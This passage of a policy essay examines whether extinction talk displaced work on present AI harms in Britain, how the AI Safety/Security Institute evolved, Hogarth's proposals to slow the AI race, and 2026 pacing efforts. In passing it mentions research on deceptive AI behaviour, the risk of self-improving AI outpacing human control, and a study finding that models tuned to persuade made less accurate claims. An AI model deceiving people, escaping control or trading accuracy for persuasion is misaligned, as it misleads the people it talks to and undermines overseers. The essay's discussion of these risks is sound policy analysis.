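If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, including the only one that is statistically significant. The exception is from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That result deserves some weight because it only just missed significance, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

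Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Campaigners have found the same preference. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argued that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. So extinction does not seem to dominate public concern about AI.

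None of this can establish how governments spend money. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a minister who assigns an official to one has one fewer for the other. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas ministers hear from company executives, advisers and lobbyists for months. And a government can neglect something that most voters care about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. It contrasts that result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that argument would require records of budgets, staff and parliamentary time, and an estimate of what officials would have done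 without the concern about extinction.

### Where the government's attention went

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) contains the fullest public evidence on Britain. The committee published it on 2 February after hearing 41 witnesses, including Hogarth. The peers concluded that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". They called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said these "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

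The committee supported this with a timeline. In April 2023 ministers had described the taskforce as a way to accelerate Britain's AI capability and encourage businesses and public services to adopt safe models. By November it had become a safety institute, and the work on public-sector use and national capability had stayed in the department. The government disbanded the AI Council in July and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September, so both advisory roles Lawrence held when he wrote in June were gone within about three months. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said the government had wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

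Witnesses disagreed about how much had changed. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said the government had "pivoted" to focus narrowly on safety and security risks. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the rhetoric had changed but the work was still balanced. A £400,000 competition for projects on fairness in AI supports her view, but the safety institute's budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, almost 90 times as much.

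That comparison is somewhat unfair. About 87% of the institute's money that year was for capital spending, leaving under £5 million for running costs such as salaries. Existing regulators also use their own budgets to deal with discrimination and data protection. Nobody showed the committee that the institute's money would otherwise have gone to fairness.

The peers' complaint suggests that the attention given to extinction might otherwise have gone to commercial goals rather than present harms. They worried mainly that Britain would miss commercial opportunities and come to depend on foreign technology companies. They did ask for more work on near-term risks, but the activities that visibly lost their place in the taskforce were adoption and industrial capability. Extinction and other extreme risks did take up a large share of the government's attention in 2023. At Bletchley Park, three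 of the four discussions about risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one with harms to society. There is much less evidence that protection from bias shrank as a result.

Private funders did not obviously turn away from present harms either. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, up from a 2021 grant of $1 million over three years. On 1 November, the day the summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

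### What the taskforce studied

When Hogarth appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023, Baroness Harding observed that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Its members included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for 11 weeks, and he promised more appointments. He also said there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge", which he wanted to address before turning to the opportunities. In April he had written that people should tackle both kinds of harm at once, but by September he was putting one set of risks first.

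Those risks were not mainly about extinction. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report gave two examples, that AI could worsen cyber-attacks and make biological attacks easier. The second report, by Hogarth (2023), listed 11 partner organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI. Only the last bears directly on machines escaping control, and cyber-attacks were already happening in 2023. O'Sullivan's description of the mandate is therefore too simple, though the critics were right that discrimination and working conditions were low priorities.

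The taskforce did assign some staff to social harms. According to *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of leading models. In October the taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury, whom techUK (2024) described as an expert in evaluating social harms, as a research director. She did not stay in that role, and early in 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating" with her, partly so that she could continue her own projects. In the same report, the institute described its first major project as a "sociotechnical evaluation" of frontier AI, one that examines people and institutions as well as the software. The institute was therefore still working on the first of Hogarth's two paths, though it had lost its most prominent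 specialist in that area.

### Bias leaves the remit

The UK government settled part of the question in February 2025, when it renamed the institute and stated in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the body "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, starting with images of child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that its focus "from the start has been on security".

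Hogarth's account fits the advisory board and the early progress reports, but not what the government had promised. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak had set up the institute to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Birtwistle told the newspaper that the change could leave a range of harms unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether anyone else in government planned to take them on. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

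The renaming is the clearest case of the institute dropping a present harm, in this case bias, but fear of extinction is a poor explanation for it. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect citizens and grow the economy, and the new priorities included fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms. A year earlier, the Lords committee had asked for faster action on cybersecurity, terrorism, child abuse material and disinformation, and for better safeguards against discrimination. The government took up much of the first request but told the institute to leave out the second. In 2025 it gave crime and national security priority over bias, which suited ministers who wanted to sound enthusiastic about AI.

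Research on wider social effects continued nonetheless. In July 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from the institute and several universities, released a study of misinformation, one of the harms that critics of extinction talk most often say governments neglect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 language models in conversations with almost 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Models trained or instructed to be persuasive changed more minds, and the methods that worked best also tended to make their claims less accurate.

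### Whether it would be a bad trade

If worry about extreme risks did take something away from the effort against bias, whether that was a mistake depends partly on how likely those risks are. The Lords committee thought it "almost certain" that no existential risk would materialise within three years and highly likely that none would within a decade. But preparing for a danger more than ten years away can wait only if it takes less time than that. The peers themselves did not really treat extreme risks as a distraction. They could not rule out a catastrophe that killed more than a thousand people in Britain, found that there were no agreed warning signs, and asked the institute to publish some as "an immediate priority".

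The answer also depends on how much good extra money would do, which is separate from which danger is worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed a pilot for an AI ombudsman, who would take up complaints from people with nowhere else to take them, and called it "a relatively modest investment". Spending on the pilot would probably help somebody within a year or two, while spending on controlling superhuman machines might achieve nothing or might matter more than all the rest. But the government had found £100 million for the taskforce, so it could have funded both.

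## Whether the race could be slowed, and what Hogarth has said in office

Hogarth came close to thinking that nobody could do anything about the danger he described. He expected the race to continue and doubted that anything short of a catastrophe would make governments act. He still proposed several ways to slow the companies down, and he then took an office from which he could have pressed for them.

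### From hearings to the Island

The essay's mildest proposal was for politicians to question AI leaders under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI. The politicians would also ask for a full record of the security problems the companies had found in their current models, and for evidence that the companies understood how those models worked. Independent experts would cross-examine the AI leaders. Hogarth asked employees of the leading laboratories to put the same questions to their bosses.

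He also wanted governments to regulate access to the most advanced chips. In spring 2023 many laboratories were waiting for new hardware to train their next generation of models, and Hogarth thought this gave governments "a window through 2023" to take control. Chips are a sensible place to start, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them and a building full of chips is harder to hide than software. But no government took control of the leading laboratories' chip supply that year.

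More ambitiously, Hogarth urged the laboratories to end their competition by co-ordinating more closely or even merging. He pointed out that OpenAI had already said in its charter that it was willing to "merge and assist". He wanted a practical plan to turn the laboratories into something like Cern, the particle physics laboratory that European governments have run together, without a profit motive, for almost 70 years.

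He went furthest in a thought experiment he called "the Island". Experts trying to build God-like AI would work in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and nobody could sell a system "off-island" until it was provably safe. Hogarth regarded alignment as unsolved, so by his own account no system could have left the Island for the foreseeable future.

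He took the idea of two sets of rules from biology. Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, is strictly controlled, and authorities have at times halted it after laboratory accidents. New drugs face lighter rules, under which a regulator approves them after clinical trials. Hogarth wanted to treat God-like AI like the viruses and narrowly useful AI like the drugs. The comparison explains well why one rule need not fit all AI, but the virus precedent is weaker than he suggested. The best-known moratorium, in the United States from 2014 to 2017, withheld federal funding from certain experiments and did not bind laboratories in other countries, whereas the Island would have to bind everyone.

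### Whether China would stop too

American and European researchers often told Hogarth that if they did not stay ahead, China might build the first AGI. But he thought the Chinese Communist Party, which has a history of controlling companies aggressively, was unlikely to let one build a machine that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping or unsettle society. He also thought American sanctions on advanced chips had probably left China unable to overtake DeepMind or OpenAI.

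kai1527427, the Substack writer who answered the essay point by point, called this passage a "sad anticlimax" and joked that Xi must consider himself God. The joke misses the real gap in the argument. A party that would not trust a company with such a machine might still build one for itself. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times saw "almost child-like geopolitical naivety" in solutions of this kind, and that is a serious charge against the Island, which works only if rival powers agree to it and can check that the others comply.

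Hogarth was right that China would not race ahead, but the lead he was counting on is small. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at carrying out cyber-attacks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If American companies alone had stopped for the six months the pause letter asked for, they could have lost most or all of that lead. They would have lost less if Chinese developers depend on copying the leaders, because a pause would leave less to copy. Either way, Chinese agreement matters much more for a long pause than for a short one.

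### Inevitability, definitions and open models

kai1527427 had a broader objection, that "if AGI can be developed, it will be developed". The writer gave attempts to prevent it "slim chances of success" and preferred to control how people use it. Hogarth's title, though, asks only for a slower race. Something can be inevitable and still arrive in ten years rather than two. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the course of AI, argued exactly this in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but they propose delaying it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

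Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, thinks surprisingly few people would have to agree to slow the race. He told Tom Reed in an interview that one could probably list fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, who could slow it if they all agreed to. He added, "None of the lab CEOs want to hear that argument," because they will consider only steps that their rivals also take. Agreement among so few people is easier to imagine, but any one of them could prevent it.

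kai1527427 also predicted that any attempt to define the AI that would become illegal "will fail miserably", and that the resulting law would breed confusion and corruption. The writer gave no reason, but there is a good one. Hogarth defined God-like AI by what the finished machine could do, and a law that applied only once somebody had built it would come too late. Legislators would have to regulate something they can observe earlier, such as the number of chips in a training run or the use of one model to develop the next. Those rules are possible to write. They will also catch some harmless work and miss some dangerous work, since a developer may reach the same ability with less hardware.

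Two witnesses who appeared beside Hogarth at the House of Lords in September 2023 raised a further difficulty, though neither was replying to his essay. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, told the Communications and Digital Committee that "we cannot put the toothpaste back in the tube" with models already "out in the wild". Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that talk of an arms race for ever larger models overlooked the spread of open ones, which anybody can download and adapt. The most powerful open language model at the time, built with funding from the government of Abu Dhabi, had come out the week before and rivalled GPT-3.5. When Meta released Llama 2, Brooks's team adapted it within days, and users downloaded the result about 300,000 times in a month.

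Innes meant this as a reason to hurry. She recalled that Britain had 12 years between the first IVF birth in 1978 and the law that regulated the field, and said it would not have 12 years for AI. By her argument and Brooks's, models that developers have already released can't be recalled, but models nobody has trained yet can still be limited. Brooks himself put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million and called it an "insurmountable barrier to entry" for small developers. But open models now follow the leading ones within months, so a government that lets a company build something dangerous may have little time before others can download an equivalent.

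### What Hogarth said once he had the job

Hogarth's statement on his appointment in June 2023 was about the shortage of safety research. At a Lords hearing that September, he said the taskforce's core objective was "state capacity", meaning expertise inside government. He thought Britain had handled IVF well because its public sector and universities understood the science, which let the country "put guardrails around the technology and decide how to steer it". With AI, the best researchers had left universities for private companies. When Hogarth arrived, the department had one researcher with a machine learning background. Eleven weeks later he had ten people with experience of the most advanced models and was trying to hire more, though private employers offered ten times the pay.

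He told the peers that companies and countries were racing to build very powerful systems, but he did not ask them to slow the race or mention Cern or the Island. He did not retract any of the essay's arguments either. He repeated the comparison with gain-of-function research, this time to argue against assuming that AI should always be open. He said a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch", while the release of an open one can be irreversible. He also worried that openness could "speed up the whole system even more" when AI's abilities had already outpaced the means to make it safe. That worry makes sense only if speed is itself a danger, which was the essay's central claim.

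His diagnosis also persisted in official documents. When the government turned the taskforce into an institute in November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". Hogarth had concluded that governments should slow development, whereas the department concluded that the first step was to understand the systems better.

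It is unclear from Hogarth's later remarks whether he still wants a slowdown. He neither repeated nor withdrew the call when he commented on the institute's renaming in 2025 or when he spoke to The New York Times in 2026 about selling his Anthropic shares. His writing about European technology companies is not evidence that he changed his mind. The chair of a government body has an obvious reason not to campaign for a policy that ministers have not adopted.

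Building expertise in government could help slow the race. A government that cannot test a model has to rely on the company's account of what it can do, and will find it hard to justify stopping anything. Hogarth's proposed hearings were similarly meant to make the companies show what they knew. But the same expertise is just as useful to ministers who want to speed up the adoption of AI, and Hogarth had promised to turn to AI's opportunities later. In office he worked on building state capacity instead of on the essay's proposals, but there isn't enough evidence to say that he had given up on them.

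### Attempts to slow down in 2026

By the end of 2026 politicians and companies had tried or proposed several measures that Hogarth's critics thought hopeless. In the bluntest example, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Four days after the withdrawal, a peer complained in a House of Lords exchange, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act.

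A government can therefore take a leading model off the market in an afternoon, using powers it already has. This is good evidence that states are not helpless, but much weaker evidence that they can slow the race. The order lasted 19 days and applied to one company. It also restricted access to finished models, whereas Hogarth wanted to control the building of new ones.

The companies have moved towards Hogarth's position more in words than in deeds. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and some voluntary steps.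 For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

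In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, found a 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. He supposed that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers could keep working with their older models in the meantime.

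Amodei would accept a longer delay if the law bound his rivals too. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, points out that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. The difference between what Amodei will do alone and what he wants the law to require is some of the best evidence for Hogarth's belief that laboratory leaders would welcome being made to slow down. Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, so the modest delay did not put investors off.

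OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. People in the industry who want limits, and have to decide what to measure, have therefore raised the same doubt about definitions as kai1527427.

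Employees have also organised, much as Hogarth hoped they would. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi discusses a letter from staff at the leading laboratories about being able to pace development. The blogger supports the letter and stresses that people can agree on preparing for a slowdown even if they disagree about whether it is needed soon.

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, which slightly weakens O'Connor's criticism. Trump and Xi discussed it in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government announced a limit on what its companies may build, and the two have not yet reached the verified agreement that Hogarth's plans need.

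### An institute that cannot say stop

On 30 November, the AI Security Institute, which Hogarth was appointed to chair, published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute's directors signed the letter, but Hogarth did not. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Their view is very close to the essay's argument, and the institute has access to models that Hogarth did not have when he wrote it.

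Burnham called the moment a "dangerous tipping point". He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and set up a cabinet committee on AI. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) he named four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
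- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

None of these limits how fast AI is developed, though the first could require developers to slow down if they cannot meet it. Burnham's requests to the companies are also voluntary.

Hogarth had predicted that governments would take notice only after a catastrophe. Burnham's speech followed a serious but smaller event, a cyber-attack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham said AI had assisted the attack, and that there had been more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Hogarth was probably too pessimistic about what it would take to get a government's attention, but his prediction that the race would continue has held up better.

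Parliament has come closest to carrying out his proposal for hearings. On 13 October MPs heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety, then immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Hogarth had wanted the companies' leaders to answer in person, but this was the sort of cross-examination he had asked for three and a half years earlier.

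In November the same MPs published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no legal right to examine models, no power to stop a dangerous one, and weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a new oversight body "with teeth". The government had resisted giving that role to the institute. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding powers, Baroness Lloyd answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits a hospital chatbot but does little about a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory, before anyone uses it.

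The institute is a poor substitute for the oversight Hogarth demanded in 2023, because companies can shut it out whenever they like. There is still a case for leaving it as it is. Companies may share more with a friendly tester than with a regulator that could punish them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But they also warn that its access depends on the companies' goodwill and has come under threat. In June a minister told the Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as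 Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Legal powers would fix that problem, but only within Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could require companies to submit their models before selling them to British customers, and could ban the development of superintelligence on British soil, as a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, urged in June 2026. Parliament could not halt a training run in California or Hangzhou. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes the G20 presidency as Britain's chance to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part.
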